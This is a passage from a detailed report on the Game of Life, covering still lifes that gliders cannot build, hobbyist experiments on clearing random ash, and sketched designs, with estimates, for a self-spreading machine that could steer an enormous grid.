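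The engines leave debris all along their paths, and every extra digit doubles the length of those paths. The debris can still be cleared because it forms a regular trail. The constructor builds corderships, which are spaceships made of several switch engines that clean up one another's debris, and these delete the trail as they fly along it. At the far end, where the engine started, the constructor builds an absorber that destroys the corderships when they arrive. The constructor therefore does the same amount of work however long the trail is. The trail is irregular where signals met the engine, so the builders had to ensure that the corderships could cope with those points too.

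Nobody has run the whole process. A recipe of *n* digits needs a starting distance of around 2<sup>*n*</sup> cells, here a number with more than 500,000 digits, which is far beyond what Golly can handle. In the demonstration, the bouncing signal supplies only the first two digits and the last 26, and two streams of added spaceships supply the rest. The evidence that the full version works is this simulation plus an argument that digits read from the distance would have the same effect. The argument is convincing, but it is weaker evidence than a direct run.

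Having few parts also doesn't make a pattern compact. Fifteen gliders inside Flint's controlled region could start in at most about 2<sup>2,053</sup> ways, since each has 10<sup>40</sup> positions, four headings and four phases. That is too few to encode even the decimal counter's share of the recipe, which is 58,173 bits long. The starting distance in the actual design has over 500,000 digits, while the side of Flint's whole grid has 31. The result therefore doesn't help fit a machine into a small square. Flint's designer doesn't need to limit the number of parts anyway, because a recipe of a few million bits fits in a negligible corner of the region.

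In September 2026, LifeWiki's article on the signal-bouncing method, *Reverse caber-tosser*, still gave 15 as the best upper bound on the count.

### Still lifes that gliders cannot build

Conway suspected that there are stable patterns no such machine can build. In an email of August 1992 he asked whether there was a "Godlike still-life, one that can only have existed for all time". Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo found one in 2022, the still life described earlier, which has a self-preserving part that no collision can build.

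They found the part with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment of true and false values meeting a list of logical constraints, and reports when none exists. Törmä and Salo took patches of 70 by 70 cells from stable repeating patterns and applied the following procedure:

1. Treat each cell of the unknown predecessor as a variable, and require that Life's rule turn the predecessor into the patch. The solver returns one solution.
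2. Ask for another solution that differs from it, and strike out the cells where the two disagree. Repeat this until the solver reports that no solution differs on the cells that remain. Those cells are then the same in every predecessor.
3. Cut the patch down to the cells that survived and start again, because a smaller patch may force less. If the procedure stops while some cells are left, every predecessor of that smaller patch contains it.

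A predecessor of a 70-by-70 patch covers 5,184 cells, so there are 2<sup>5,184</sup> candidates, too many to check one by one. The final patch comes from a pattern that repeats every six cells in both directions. After trimming, it fits in a 22-by-28-cell rectangle. The theorem depends on the solver's result that no other predecessor exists. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* points out that anyone can check this by running a solver again.

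The patch needs extra live cells around it to be stable. The first complete still life containing it had 374 cells. Oscar Cunningham reduced this to 306 and proved, again with SAT solvers, that no smaller still life contains that patch. Other patches have since led to smaller unbuildable still lifes. LifeWiki's *400spartans*, on the hobbyist of that name, traces the record from 278 cells in September 2023 to 154 in April 2025, the smallest example known. By December 2025, hobbyists had found glider recipes for every still life of up to 23 cells, including all 1,646,147 with exactly 23. The smallest unbuildable still life must therefore have between 24 and 154 cells.

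In the forum thread *Stable patterns which are not glider-constructible*, Greene conjectured that there is another kind of unbuildable still life, one with many possible ancestors, none of which gliders can build. The solver's test would miss these still lifes because they contain no self-preserving part.

None of this prevents building a face out of blocks. It does rule out protecting a machine by surrounding it with a wall of the self-preserving pattern, because a glider can destroy the patch and nothing can then rebuild it.

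### Machines of 2025 and 2026

On 1 December 2025 a hobbyist known as Hippo.69 completed a spaceship that is one cell high at one point in its cycle, after a collaboration that began in 2016. The starting row is 3.7 billion cells long, according to nooks's post *1D Conway's Life glider found, 3.7B cells long*, and commenters on the post say it moves two cells every 133,076,755,768 steps. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* describes how it works. A reaction burns along the row like a fuse, and the spacing of the blinkers determines which spaceships it emits. These spaceships build a tape reader by slow salvo. The reader decodes instructions from blinkers further along the row and builds a universal constructor, which rebuilds the whole row two cells further on.

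Five weeks later Hippo.69 had a version less than a quarter as long. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship 2* gives its length as 795,435,669 cells, of which 6,287,417 are live, and its period as 28,409,785,756 steps. Even if it moved only two cells per period, it would cross Flint's grid in about 1.4 × 10<sup>40</sup> steps, a tiny fraction of the time allowed. Hobbyists can evidently plan and carry out millions of exact collisions in sequence, as long as nothing interferes.

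Random debris would immediately interfere with these constructions. The corderships in the 15-glider design can clear an immense trail because the designers knew what it contained, but ash has no repeating pattern and includes objects that nobody has catalogued. A construction arm also requires a known path. If an unexpected block sits on its lane, the next glider hits the block instead of the elbow. The elbow doesn't move, but the recipe continues as if it had, so every later glider leaves on the wrong lane.

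## Experiments on clearing random debris

A builder who doesn't know what lies in a lane can still fire gliders down it and hope they eventually clear a path. Hobbyists have tried this and more careful methods, and described the results in forum posts and comments. Most of these reports don't give the number of runs or error bars, so the tests are good evidence of what can happen in a simulator but weak evidence of how often it happens.

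### One lane through the ash

The idea came from an accident that a hobbyist known as itaibn described in the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*. itaibn had disturbed a breeder, a pattern that keeps building new guns, and the resulting chaos destroyed most of the guns. One survived, and its gliders cut through the debris in front of it and reached open space. By January 2015, itaibn had deliberately tested the effect.

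In the first test, itaibn released gliders by hand from one point into a large patch of debris, waiting each time until the last collision had settled. Debris grew back to the launch point twice before the gliders broke through, after about 460 cells.

Later tests used a script. The version itaibn posted fills a diagonal strip about 10,000 cells long, with each cell equally likely to be live or dead, and lets it settle for 20,000 steps. Cornu and Hilhorst found that virtually every grid they tried settled within that time. The script then releases gliders at regular intervals from one end of the strip.

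| Steps between gliders | What itaibn concluded |
|---|---|
| 30 or 100 | Seems not to cut a path |
| 200 | Cuts a path, at about 20 gliders per cell gained |
| 1,000 | Seems to cut a path |
| Odd numbers | Probably fails, though some runs gained a few thousand cells before retreating |

In some runs the gliders cleared 10,000 cells, which is the whole strip in the posted script. itaibn called this "a pretty conclusive demonstration", but warned that the tests were ad hoc, that chance played a large part in each run, and that none of the results had been checked statistically. Lightweight spaceships seemed unable to cut a path.

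The short intervals probably fail because each glider arrives while the previous collision is still active, and adds to it. At odd intervals, successive gliders meet a blinker in alternate orientations, because it turns at every step, but it isn't clear why that should make the path close up.

The script also made the task easier than it would be for a real machine. Before placing each glider, it clears a patch of six cells by five at the launch point, including any debris that has grown back into it. That debris would probably wreck a real gun.

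### Why the average decides the outcome

A random walk is a useful model of these tests. Let *X* be the length of the clear path from the gun to the first obstacle. Each glider changes *X* by a random amount with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If these changes are independent, the expected change in *X* after *n* gliders is *nμ*, with a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*.

Take *μ* = 1/20 of a cell, which is itaibn's rate for gliders 200 steps apart, and suppose for illustration that *σ* is 5 cells:

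| Gliders fired | Expected gain | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 cells | 50 cells |
| 10,000 | 500 cells | 500 cells |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 cells | 5,000 cells |

For the first 10,000 gliders, chance matters more than the trend, so *μ* can hardly be estimated from short runs. This fits itaibn's remark that a path could gain or lose hundreds of cells by luck.

In the long run, however, the sign of *μ* settles the matter:

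- **If *μ* is positive**, the chance that a path of length *x* ever closes all the way back to the gun is about e<sup>−2*μx*/*σ*²</sup>. With the numbers above, that is 2 per cent for a path of 1,000 cells and 0.03 per cent for one of 2,000. A gun that starts with enough open space in front of it will probably never be reached.
- **If *μ* is zero**, the path is certain to close eventually, however long it has become.
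- **If *μ* is negative**, the path closes and seldom gets far first. At −1/20 of a cell per glider, the chance of ever gaining 10,000 cells is about e<sup>−40</sup>, or 4 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

A slight difference in the average collision is therefore enough to turn a method that works over any distance into one that fails.

The runs of 10,000 cells are good evidence against a clearly negative average, but they don't quite prove a positive one. Because the script wipes the launch point, a path that closes up starts again. A walk with no trend, restarted this way, needs about *L*²/*σ*² gliders to reach a distance *L*. If *σ* is 5 cells, clearing the strip would take four million gliders, 20 times as many as itaibn's rate implies. If *σ* is 22 cells, it would take about 200,000, which matches that rate. Few single collisions are likely to shift the obstacle 22 cells, but debris that builds up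 over many gliders has the same effect as larger steps. Testing a strip twice as long would settle the question, because clearing it would take twice as many gliders if there is a trend and four times as many if there is none. itaibn did not report such a test.

### Crystals, catchers and stray gliders

Debris can grow back towards a gun in a regular pattern. A few gliders hit an arrangement of still lifes and recreate it slightly nearer the gun, leaving extra objects behind, and the next few gliders repeat the process. Hobbyists call this a crystal. One of them warned itaibn that a crystal usually destroys the gun when it arrives. Greene added that, at longer even intervals, a common crystal starts as soon as the leading glider hits the wrong kind of block, so he suggested odd intervals.

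In the tests, however, even intervals did better overall. itaibn saw them produce many crystals, but the crystals broke up again. A crystal is wider than the lane that feeds it, so it eventually hits ash beside the path and loses its regular form. itaibn suspected that this cycle of growth and collapse helped to clear the path, but did not know how.

An eater in the wrong place is more serious, because it can absorb every glider in the stream and remain intact. The random walk then stops for good. Using published counts of the objects in ash, itaibn first estimated that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it, but later withdrew the figure because it was far too high.

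Two gliders can collide to form an eater, so each glider that the debris emits into the stream is another chance to produce one. The next glider in the stream may destroy the eater.

Many other objects can block a lane. When a glider hits the end of a snake, an aircraft carrier or a similar still life in the right place, the glider turns into a boat beside it. The next glider destroys both the boat and itself, which restores the original arrangement, so this kind of catcher can absorb gliders in pairs indefinitely. itaibn found that the most common catcher of this type used a beacon, an oscillator made of two blocks that touch at a corner and flicker. It could stop any regular stream, although itaibn expected irregular timing to destroy it. Another forum member proposed a pseudo-random stream on closely spaced lanes to deal with both crystals and catchers.

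itaibn kept no count of blocked lanes and gave no new estimate. For Flint's grid the exact figure hardly matters, since 2.6 million cells is a negligible part of a side of 10<sup>30</sup>. Any machine that relies on cleared lanes will meet blocked ones constantly and needs a way round them.

Collisions also send gliders back towards the gun. Two came straight back along the path in the first test, and itaibn thought a machine might use them to measure the path's length. A glider that returns slightly to one side is much more harmful, because it hits something at the edge of the path and scatters debris across a stretch that was already clear. In the random walk, this is one long step backwards.

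### Two lanes and twenty

A construction arm needs more than one open lane because it must have room for its elbow and for the gliders that leave it at right angles. itaibn tried to widen the path by firing 1,000 gliders down one lane, then 1,000 down a lane one cell over, and repeating. This seemed to work at first, but further tests showed that it did not, according to the correction of 21 January 2015.

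Cunningham tried a much wider path in 2021 and described the result in a comment on Flint's post. He fired gliders slowly into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that the average collision would destroy more ash than it made. Instead the debris built up, and what he called a stalagmite of ash grew towards the source of the gliders. JenniferRM, another commenter, had seen the same thing in an earlier, similar experiment with glider guns. Neither gave the interval between gliders, the number of runs or the size of the field.

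These results are compatible with itaibn's. A glider that turns one object into three still helps clear a single lane if all three land outside it. In a band of twenty lanes, many of the new objects land inside the band, and the gliders have to remove those too. A smaller share of the debris escapes at the sides of a wider band, so gliders can clear a very wide band only if the average collision removes more debris than it creates. The most likely explanation is that a single glider hitting ash at random creates slightly more debris than it removes, but gliders can still clear one lane by pushing the surplus aside. Nobody has measured this directly, and the tests may also have differed in timing.

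JenniferRM expected that no stream of gliders could clean up arbitrary ash. She thought a stream might manage it if given details of the ash ahead, and suspected that a law like the second law of thermodynamics governs how much detail it would need. Another commenter replied that Life is not reversible, so disorder can decrease across the whole grid. That removes one reason for thinking the task impossible, but doesn't show how to do it.

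### Scanning the edge of the ash

Gliders in a well-chosen formation might do better than single gliders. The hobbyist mscibing pursued this idea from July 2021 onwards in *Clearing Ash*, a thread on the same forum. The posts are signed Andrew Wade, which is also the name of the person who built the self-copying spaceship Gemini.

The first plan was to fire a volley, a group of three gliders in fixed formation, along the face of the ash to hit only the outermost objects. If the leading glider came out at the far end, the next volley was fired slightly closer to the ash. If it didn't, the next volley was fired from much further back, in case the collision had thrown debris outwards. The plan required open space beside the ash and protection for anything that stray gliders might hit.

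It failed because too many collisions set off large bursts of activity, which mscibing called blow-ups. Two formations cleared the debris of the seven-cell acorn when it lay in one particular orientation, but they did very badly on ash in general. A formation therefore has to be tested on a lot of ash to show that it works in general.

By early September 2021 mscibing had a better method, which probes the ash one position at a time, row by row. The volleys now come from the open side, and the formation is one that disturbs the commonest objects as little as possible. The version of October 2021 works like this:

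1. A heavyweight spaceship and three gliders converge on the chosen position.
2. Nine further volleys follow, each made up of a lightweight spaceship and two gliders. They remove what the probe would leave behind after hitting any of the eight commonest objects in ash.
3. Each of the nine sends back a glider if nothing has gone wrong.
4. If one of these signals fails to appear, the scan retreats 80 rows and works forward again over a limited stretch of the edge.

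The script detects only whether the signal returned, not what the probe hit or whether it hit anything, so it has to fire all nine clean-up volleys every time. The signal can also be misleading. Greene found that a pair of neighbouring blocks made the September version explode while the signal glider still came back, so the scan would have continued despite the explosion.

mscibing posted three versions of this method, which compare as follows. The times are calculated from the waits written into each script, and they leave out retreats.

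| Version | Test field | Steps per position | Stray gliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Trail of debris, scanned over a width of 512 cells | 66,000 | Deleted by the script |
| October 2021 | Random square, 1,400 cells a side | 147,000 | Deleted by the script |
| June 2022 | Random rectangle, 1,400 by 1,550 cells | 590,000 | Stopped by rows of blocks |

The debris in the September test came from a puffer, a moving pattern that leaves a trail. Another hobbyist ran the script until it had removed the whole trail, which took 1.18 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps. That is enough for about 18 million probes, but the strip contained only about 2.6 million cells, so retreats made the job roughly seven times as long. The delay would be worse on a wider field, because a wider row causes more blow-ups and each one sends the scan back over the full width. From October onwards, the scan went back over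 only the area near each blow-up.

That version also dealt with corners. A machine in the middle of a field of ash would have to clear an expanding area around itself, and the probe performs badly where two edges of that area meet. mscibing could advance all eight corners of an octagon, using a rounded corner and leaving out a few clean-up volleys. The test also used real ash, from a random square that began with 30 per cent of its cells live. That starting density leads to the same final density as a half-filled grid.

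In all three versions, the script stands in for machinery that had not been built. It places gliders and spaceships directly on the grid instead of firing them from guns, and it also reads the signals. According to its notes, Life circuitry could do both jobs, which is plausible given what hobbyists have built in empty space. But that circuitry would have to be near the ash, where it could be hit.

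### When retreats pay off

A method with retreats can succeed only if cleaning up after one blow-up causes, on average, fewer than one further blow-up. If that average is *m*, each further blow-up causes *m* more, so the expected total is 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *m*) when *m* is below 1. The expected total, including the first blow-up, is 2 at *m* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. Once *m* reaches 1, the expected total is infinite, and the scan falls further and further behind.

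This condition plays the same role as the sign of *μ* for a single lane. The scripts seem to satisfy it, but perhaps only barely. An earlier design for the protective blocks caused a few more blow-ups whenever a glider had damaged them, which was enough to stop progress. mscibing described the method as "quite marginal".

### Armour and its limits

The June 2022 version puts rows of blocks between the ash and the place where the machinery would stand, to stop gliders. Greene explained that blocks are better for this than eaters, even though eaters survive the gliders they absorb. An eater works on one lane, but a glider on some of the other lanes sets off a reaction that produces more gliders. A block and a glider destroy each other on six adjacent lanes. On the remaining lanes where they collide, the block moves or a larger burst of activity begins, but no glider comes out as long as there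 is enough space around it. Blocks are also easy to build, and the clean-up volleys can remove whatever is left of them.

The armour needs a gap to let the signal glider through, and stray gliders can enter by the same gap. The script therefore catches the signal with a still life of the type that blocks lanes. One glider hits it and forms a boat, and the next removes the boat, so a stray glider on that lane changes a reading without damaging anything.

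With this armour, mscibing reported one or two stray gliders for every 100,000 cells cleared, the only failure rate given for any of these experiments. A forum member guessed that a self-copying machine might need to clear ten billion cells to make room for its copy. At the reported rate, 100,000 to 200,000 stray gliders would get through, and any one of them could wreck an unprotected part. More rows of blocks should stop more gliders, but nobody has measured how quickly the rate would fall.

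The process is also "horribly slow", as mscibing put it, but this matters less for Flint's question. At 590,000 steps per position, clearing ten billion cells would take about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps, not counting retreats, and Flint allows 10<sup>60</sup>. Clearing the whole grid would still require a very large number of cleaners working at once.

The threat that most worried mscibing was a glider gun in the ash, which the method cannot handle. Each block stops about one glider, so a steady stream soon uses up the blocks, however many rows there are. Cunningham pointed out that most guns that form in ash are destroyed by the chaos they cause, and that the survivors fire until an eater forms in the stream and blocks it. If the machine clears this eater, the stream comes straight at it. The machine might be able to approach such a gun from behind, but it would first have to detect it. Switch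 engines that emit gliders are a similar danger, and a damaged machine could itself turn into a gun.

Guns are at least very rare. The random fillings in Catagolue's census cover some 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> cells and had produced no Gosper gun, so a machine that clears ten billion cells is very unlikely to meet one. However, the census can't rule out guns on a grid of 10<sup>60</sup> cells, and it used small separate squares, where debris from different places never meets.

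### Opinions and later searches

These experiments partly changed Greene's mind. In his replies to itaibn, he had thought it "just barely possible" that any reaction could reduce ash to empty space on average, and had expected one explosion after another. About a year after Flint's post, he commented there that a workable way of clearing space looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. He wrote that it would not be foolproof, but that a success rate above 99 per cent might be possible.

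Greene's experience gives his opinion some weight, but the simulations don't yet support a figure like that. They have produced single lanes up to 10,000 cells long, a cleared puffer trail, and steady progress along the edges of random fields 1,400 cells wide. To reach 99 per cent on Flint's grid, a method would have to keep working over an area about 10<sup>54</sup> times as large as those fields, or recover from its failures faster than they occur.

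It is uncertain whether Flint's post prompted any of this work. itaibn's tests predate the post by at least six years. mscibing started the *Clearing Ash* thread about two months after the post, which suggests a connection, but introduced it simply as a problem about patterns that clear the ash around them, and the first person to reply had already thought about that problem. Cunningham and Greene followed both discussions and added links to the new experiments under Flint's post.

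Hobbyists have continued the search on a small scale. In 2025 or later, glider_rider posted in the same thread a slow salvo that, when repeated, "appears to be able to bore through ash fairly consistently", but gave no figures and had no good explanation of why it works. In the summer of 2026, PK22 was looking for ash-clearing volleys made of the larger spaceships. According to a post by Entity Valkyrie 2 in the thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, the search turned up a reaction in which a block absorbs a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship together. Several members then competed to build the smallest oscillator around that reaction. The post mentions no volley that clears ash.

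## Designs for a machine that could steer the whole grid

A machine that could steer the whole grid would have to clear ash, survive its surroundings, spread across the grid, draw the picture and stop. Nobody has built one. The proposals are short sketches in forum posts and comments, and all are engineering conjecture. Flint's figures and the known properties of ash are enough to check some of their claims. The sketches contain almost no arithmetic, so this report adds the estimates below, most of which are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

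### Greene's test-and-clear machine

Dave Greene described the earliest of these designs in January 2009, in a reply to Shintyakov's post about ash. He admitted that it took a good deal of "hand-waving", since it depends on a reaction that nobody had found. It works like this:

1. Put a screen of blocks between the machine and the ash to absorb stray gliders.
2. Reach past the screen and set off a test reaction at one cell. The reaction should cleanly destroy most common objects.
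3. Wait for an "all clear" signal, which comes back only if nothing disturbed the reaction. That means the cell was empty.
4. If the signal arrives, move on to the next cell.
5. If it doesn't, assume that the reaction hit something and scattered an unknown amount of new debris. Repair the screen if necessary and start again from the first cell.
6. Once every cell in the plot has passed, build a copy of the machine there.

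In his later replies to itaibn in *Life inside the game of life*, Greene explained how the machine might extend an arm to test a cell. It first fires pairs of gliders along two nearby lanes until they have probably cleared a path, then pushes a block down the path to act as the arm's elbow. The designer should choose lanes that keep this push very narrow, because a wide reaction would hit junk at the edges of the path. The arm then sets off a spark, a small burst of cells that soon dies out, beside the cell under test. If the space is empty, the same reaction releases a glider, which a still life near the elbow turns back towards the machine. If no glider returns, the machine clears the path again, pushes out a new elbow and restarts the tests.

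Restarting from the first cell adds many steps, but the total stays far below the 10<sup>60</sup> that Flint allows. A forum member guessed that a copy might need a plot of ten billion cells, which would contain about 67 million objects. If each object forces one restart, on average halfway through the plot, the machine makes about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> tests. At 590,000 steps per test, the pace of mscibing's slowest script, it needs 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> steps.

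Explosions are a more serious problem. Greene thought the variety of objects in ash might well set off one explosion after another, so that the machine never got anywhere. But he also noted that an explosion turns an unusual object into fresh ash, which consists mostly of common objects that the test can handle. The machine can make progress only if each explosion causes fewer than one more on average, and mscibing's scans seem to barely meet that condition.

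An object can also absorb the test and recover its shape. No signal returns, so the machine restarts, reaches the same cell and fails again. Greene expected any simple version of the design to fall into this loop quickly. He proposed that the machine keep track of its attempts and switch to a different reaction if one keeps failing. It has to switch because the same test on the same still life always gives the same result.

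The most dangerous failure is a false signal that a plot is clear. Greene pointed out that some arrangements of objects would send back a glider of their own when a spark went off near them, and the machine would then build its copy on top of debris. With 67 million objects in a plot, no more than about one in 100 million can give a false signal if at least half of the plots are to be truly clear. A single reaction is unlikely to be that reliable, since the pair of neighbouring blocks that caused a false signal in mscibing's September 2021 version is surely much more common than that. A second sweep with a different reaction could reach that level if each reaction missed one object in 10,000 and the misses were independent, because only one object in 100 million would then get past both.

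### Walls and bombardment

The commenter Gurkenglas, replying to Flint, proposed a plan that depends on a wall that protects everything on one side from anything on the other. The wall surrounds the controlled region except for an opening about 100 cells wide, which has ten thousand gates one behind another in case something breaks through. The machine waits 10<sup>40</sup> steps for the exterior to settle, then opens the gates and sends out ships that cover everything in gliders. It repeats this ten billion times, with the same wait after each round. More ships then identify the remaining objects and dismantle them one by one, leaving an empty grid to draw on.

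The waiting takes 10<sup>50</sup> steps, a ten-billionth of the time available. The weak point is the bombardment, which Gurkenglas expected to stir up the ash and leave it less disordered each round. The first settling does reduce disorder, because it turns a half-filled grid into ash. But a wide range of starting states settle into ash of the same density, so ash that gliders have thoroughly stirred up should return to about that density. A lighter bombardment might behave differently, but when Cunningham fired gliders down twenty lanes, debris built up. Ten billion rounds may therefore achieve no more than one. The ships would also have to get through the ash, and an ordinary spaceship hits something within a few dozen cells.

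Nobody has shown that the wall can exist either. Commenters raised this problem under the 2011 LessWrong post *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*. One wrote that a barrier of eaters is not impermeable, and that a pattern has to take its barrier down to expand. This commenter expected most self-reproducing patterns in a random field to be "shot to pieces". Ten years later, JBlack, commenting on Flint's post, strongly expected that no pattern could withstand a random exterior.

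Gurkenglas proposed that the machine expand by advancing its walls after claiming some territory. If it builds each new wall before removing the old one, it is never unprotected. But it must build the new wall on ground it has only just cleared.

### A buffer of blocks

A wall that stops everything may be unnecessary. Cunningham suggested a border a million cells thick that would need only randomly scattered blocks at a density of 0.1 per cent. Another commenter similarly suggested a large empty buffer in front of a wall, which could fill up with ash.

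Cunningham gave no calculation, but his figures look generous. If 0.1 per cent of the cells are live, there is one block in every 4,000 cells. A glider and a block annihilate each other if the glider approaches along any of six adjacent lanes, so a glider entering the border should be destroyed this way after about 670 cells. Its chance of crossing a million cells without such a collision is about e<sup>−1,500</sup>. Other collisions would also stop gliders. Some leave debris, but none sends out another glider if the blocks are far enough apart.

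The border also has about 250 spare blocks for each cell of its length. As the exterior settles, it is very unlikely to send that many gliders per cell of the boundary, because only gliders that start nearby can reach the boundary before hitting something else.

The gliders from a permanent gun outside, however, would use up the 1,500 or so blocks in their way almost as fast as they could fly, and would break through after about four million steps. The controlled region is 10<sup>20</sup> cells a side, so the designer can easily guard against this by placing the machine deep in the region's outer corner, behind a border trillions of times as thick as Cunningham's. Only a gun near the boundary that happened to point straight at the machine would then be a threat. The census found no Gosper gun in 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> cells of random fillings, which suggests that such a gun is very unlikely.

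The first machine is therefore probably safe while the exterior settles. This is considerable progress towards an answer, because JBlack's objection and others like it concern that stage. But the protection comes from empty land that the designer prepared in advance. A copy in the exterior has only the land that it or its parent has cleared.

### Sensing, speed and hidden guns

Gurkenglas's plan also requires ships that can tell one object from another. In the comments on Flint's post, Cunningham replied that a sensor creates more chaos to clear up when it collides with something unexpected. Flint had imagined firing a fairly large structure into the surroundings and reading the gliders that came back. He accepted that this would alter whatever it measured and could never read single cells.

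The objection is sound. Nothing in Life acts at a distance, so a pattern can detect an object only by bringing live cells into contact with it, and most objects change when that happens. But a clearing machine doesn't have to preserve what it detects. It only has to detect that a place is now empty, which Greene's returning glider is meant to show. The remaining problem is the debris that sensing makes, so the question is whether the average test removes more than it adds.

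Another commenter, chasmani, pointed out that information in Life travels no faster than a glider, so a machine could not detect an approaching glider in time to build something in front of it. Flint replied that signals in the brain travel far more slowly than light, yet people learn about their surroundings from the light that reaches them. He added that a single photon would disrupt most computers built at the scale of a few atoms. He said people seldom build computers that small because larger ones are easier to make, while people designing for Life tend to start at the smallest scale.

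There is also a gap in chasmani's premise. Nothing outruns a glider across empty space, but a signal along a prepared wire can. Suppose a detector stands 10,000 cells out along a diagonal. A glider takes 40,000 steps to cover that distance, and a signal on the faster of the two known diagonal wires takes 15,000. The machine would have 25,000 steps of warning if the wire stayed intact.

The machine seldom needs a warning, though. Blocks stop gliders without any reaction from the machine. Settled ash emits no gliders unless it contains a gun, so the machine's own work causes nearly every later stray glider. The machine can test one cell and then wait until everything is quiet. Donald Hobson argued in the comments on Flint's post that if the surroundings change quickly, they will be completely different by the time a machine has worked out what to do. That is true of an explosion, which the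 machine can only wait out, but settled ash stays as it is for as long as the machine needs.

Hidden guns remain a problem. If a machine clears away the eater blocking a gun, the gun's stream escapes. The census could easily have missed guns that occur once in every 10<sup>17</sup> cells. At that density, only one in ten million plots of ten billion cells would contain a gun, so guns would hardly slow the spread of the machines, but the whole grid would contain 10<sup>43</sup> guns.

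Clearing the ash makes each of these guns more dangerous, because a stray glider that would soon have hit something in the ash instead flies on until it hits a machine or part of the finished picture. The machines should leave a thin scattering of blocks behind them, which would absorb single gliders and delay a stream until the machines could attack the gun from behind.

### Reach and time

A machine working from inside the controlled region, without copying itself, could not do all this with straight fire alone. Flint's figures rule it out, since the region is 10<sup>20</sup> cells a side and sits in the corner of a grid 10<sup>30</sup> cells a side.

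- Spaceships that travel right along the region's rows cover a band of 10<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>30</sup> = 10<sup>50</sup> cells.
- Spaceships that travel down its columns cover another 10<sup>50</sup>.
- Gliders that leave towards the far corner cover a diagonal band. A square of side 10<sup>20</sup> touches about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> diagonals, each up to 10<sup>30</sup> cells long, so this band has about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> cells.

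The total is about 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> cells out of 10<sup>60</sup>, or one cell in 2.5 billion. If opposite edges of the grid are joined, gliders on the other diagonal add another 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. Spaceships that fly at a slant, such as Gemini, add at most 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> for each new slope, so covering the grid would take about five billion slopes. This assumes every lane stays open all the way across.

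The machine must therefore build outposts, which can turn signals and fire in new directions. The number needed depends on how far a lane can run before something blocks it. itaibn's estimate of 2.6 million cells for that distance turned out to be far too high. Even if a lane could run a million cells, covering the grid would take 10<sup>24</sup> rows of 10<sup>24</sup> outposts, or 10<sup>48</sup> in total.

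Time is a weaker constraint than distance. Flint's limit allows one step per cell, and mscibing's slowest script takes 590,000 steps per cell. At that rate, at least 590,000 cleaners have to work at once from start to finish, or several times as many allowing for retreats. Any design with enough outposts to reach everywhere has far more cleaners than that.

A machine that copies itself can also cross the grid within the time limit. With plots of ten billion cells, each 100,000 cells a side, the far corner is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> plots away along rows and columns. Clearing one plot takes about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps if the machine never retreats, so the front takes about 10<sup>41</sup> steps to reach the corner. If every object sends the machine back to the first cell, it takes about 4 × 10<sup>48</sup> steps. Both figures are so far below the limit that a method a billion times as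 slow would still finish in time.

By then there would be about 10<sup>50</sup> copies, one for each plot. Even a failure that affects one copy in a trillion trillion would happen 10<sup>26</sup> times. The machines can't avoid such failures, so the design has to keep them from spreading.

### Machines that spread

Several commenters on Flint's post concluded that a pattern that could steer the whole grid would have to spread. In the comments, Hobson suggested a "wall glider", a moving front that would destroy almost anything in its path, followed by crude self-copying machines. He offered this only as a possibility, and no known pattern behaves this way.

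A wide front would have to repair itself, even if it could destroy almost anything it met. One that stretched across the whole controlled region would meet about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> objects each time it advanced a dozen cells. Roughly one object in a hundred is outside the nine common types, so about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> of these would be unusual. The front would also have to widen as it advanced, or it would clear only a narrow band.

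itaibn's idea in *Life inside the game of life* was to clear as little as possible. The machine would consist of narrow lanes with simple logic gates where they cross, so each clearing would need to be only the size of one gate. Objects that turn a particular group of gliders sideways are much smaller than ordinary reflectors, which would help. The machine could check a lane by firing gliders down it repeatedly. Occasionally one should come straight back, and if none ever does, an eater or a crystal is probably blocking the lane. itaibn recognised that a network like this would be harder to copy. It would also need wider clearings wherever it had to draw.

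Lionel Levine, another commenter on Flint's post, thought that the control question has a positive answer and that an "infectious Turing machine" would be enough. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time. Levine began with an easier problem, in which a program on a small part of the tape has to draw a face on the rest. He observed that this is easy whatever the rest of the tape contains, whereas Kennaway's symmetric exterior shows that no pattern in Life can succeed in every case. He thought that Life is harder because of errors.

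The squares of a tape do nothing until the head arrives and overwrites them, and nothing on the tape can damage the head. In Life, the head would itself be made of cells, so debris in its path could break it. A machine that was infectious in the ordinary sense of the word would turn the cells around it into more machinery, and to do so it would need the same kind of clearing reaction as Greene's.

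Better software can solve part of the problem. Computer scientists have designed Turing machines that keep working despite rare random faults, even when a cluster of faults leaves the head in the middle of a long stretch of corrupted tape. But in that model the head still works after a fault and follows its rules again, whereas a broken construction arm in Life stays broken until another machine replaces it. Copies of the machine would have to check and rebuild their neighbours, and none of the sketches includes a method for doing this.

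In a comment on Flint's post, itaibn argued that ash in the exterior is statistically the same everywhere, so a strategy that works in one place should work across the whole grid. This makes all these designs more plausible, since the designer can find the strategy by trial and error in a simulator and build it into the starting pattern.

### Greene's better-than-even condition

In *Life inside the game of life*, Greene wrote that the clearing method "just has to fail less than one time in two", because the number of machines would then still grow on average. This argument can be made exact with a branching process, a standard population model in which each individual independently has a random number of offspring.

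Suppose each copy attempts two offspring and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. The average is 1.2 offspring per copy. Let *q* be the chance that the line descended from one founder eventually dies out. That happens only if both attempts come to nothing. An attempt comes to nothing if it fails, with probability 0.4, or if it succeeds but the offspring's own line dies out, with probability 0.6*q*. So

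*q* = (0.4 + 0.6*q*)².

The solutions are 1 and 4/9. The extinction probability of a branching process is the smaller solution, so a single founder's line dies out with probability 4/9, or about 0.44. If 20 founders start independently, the chance that all their lines die out is (4/9)<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>−7</sup>.

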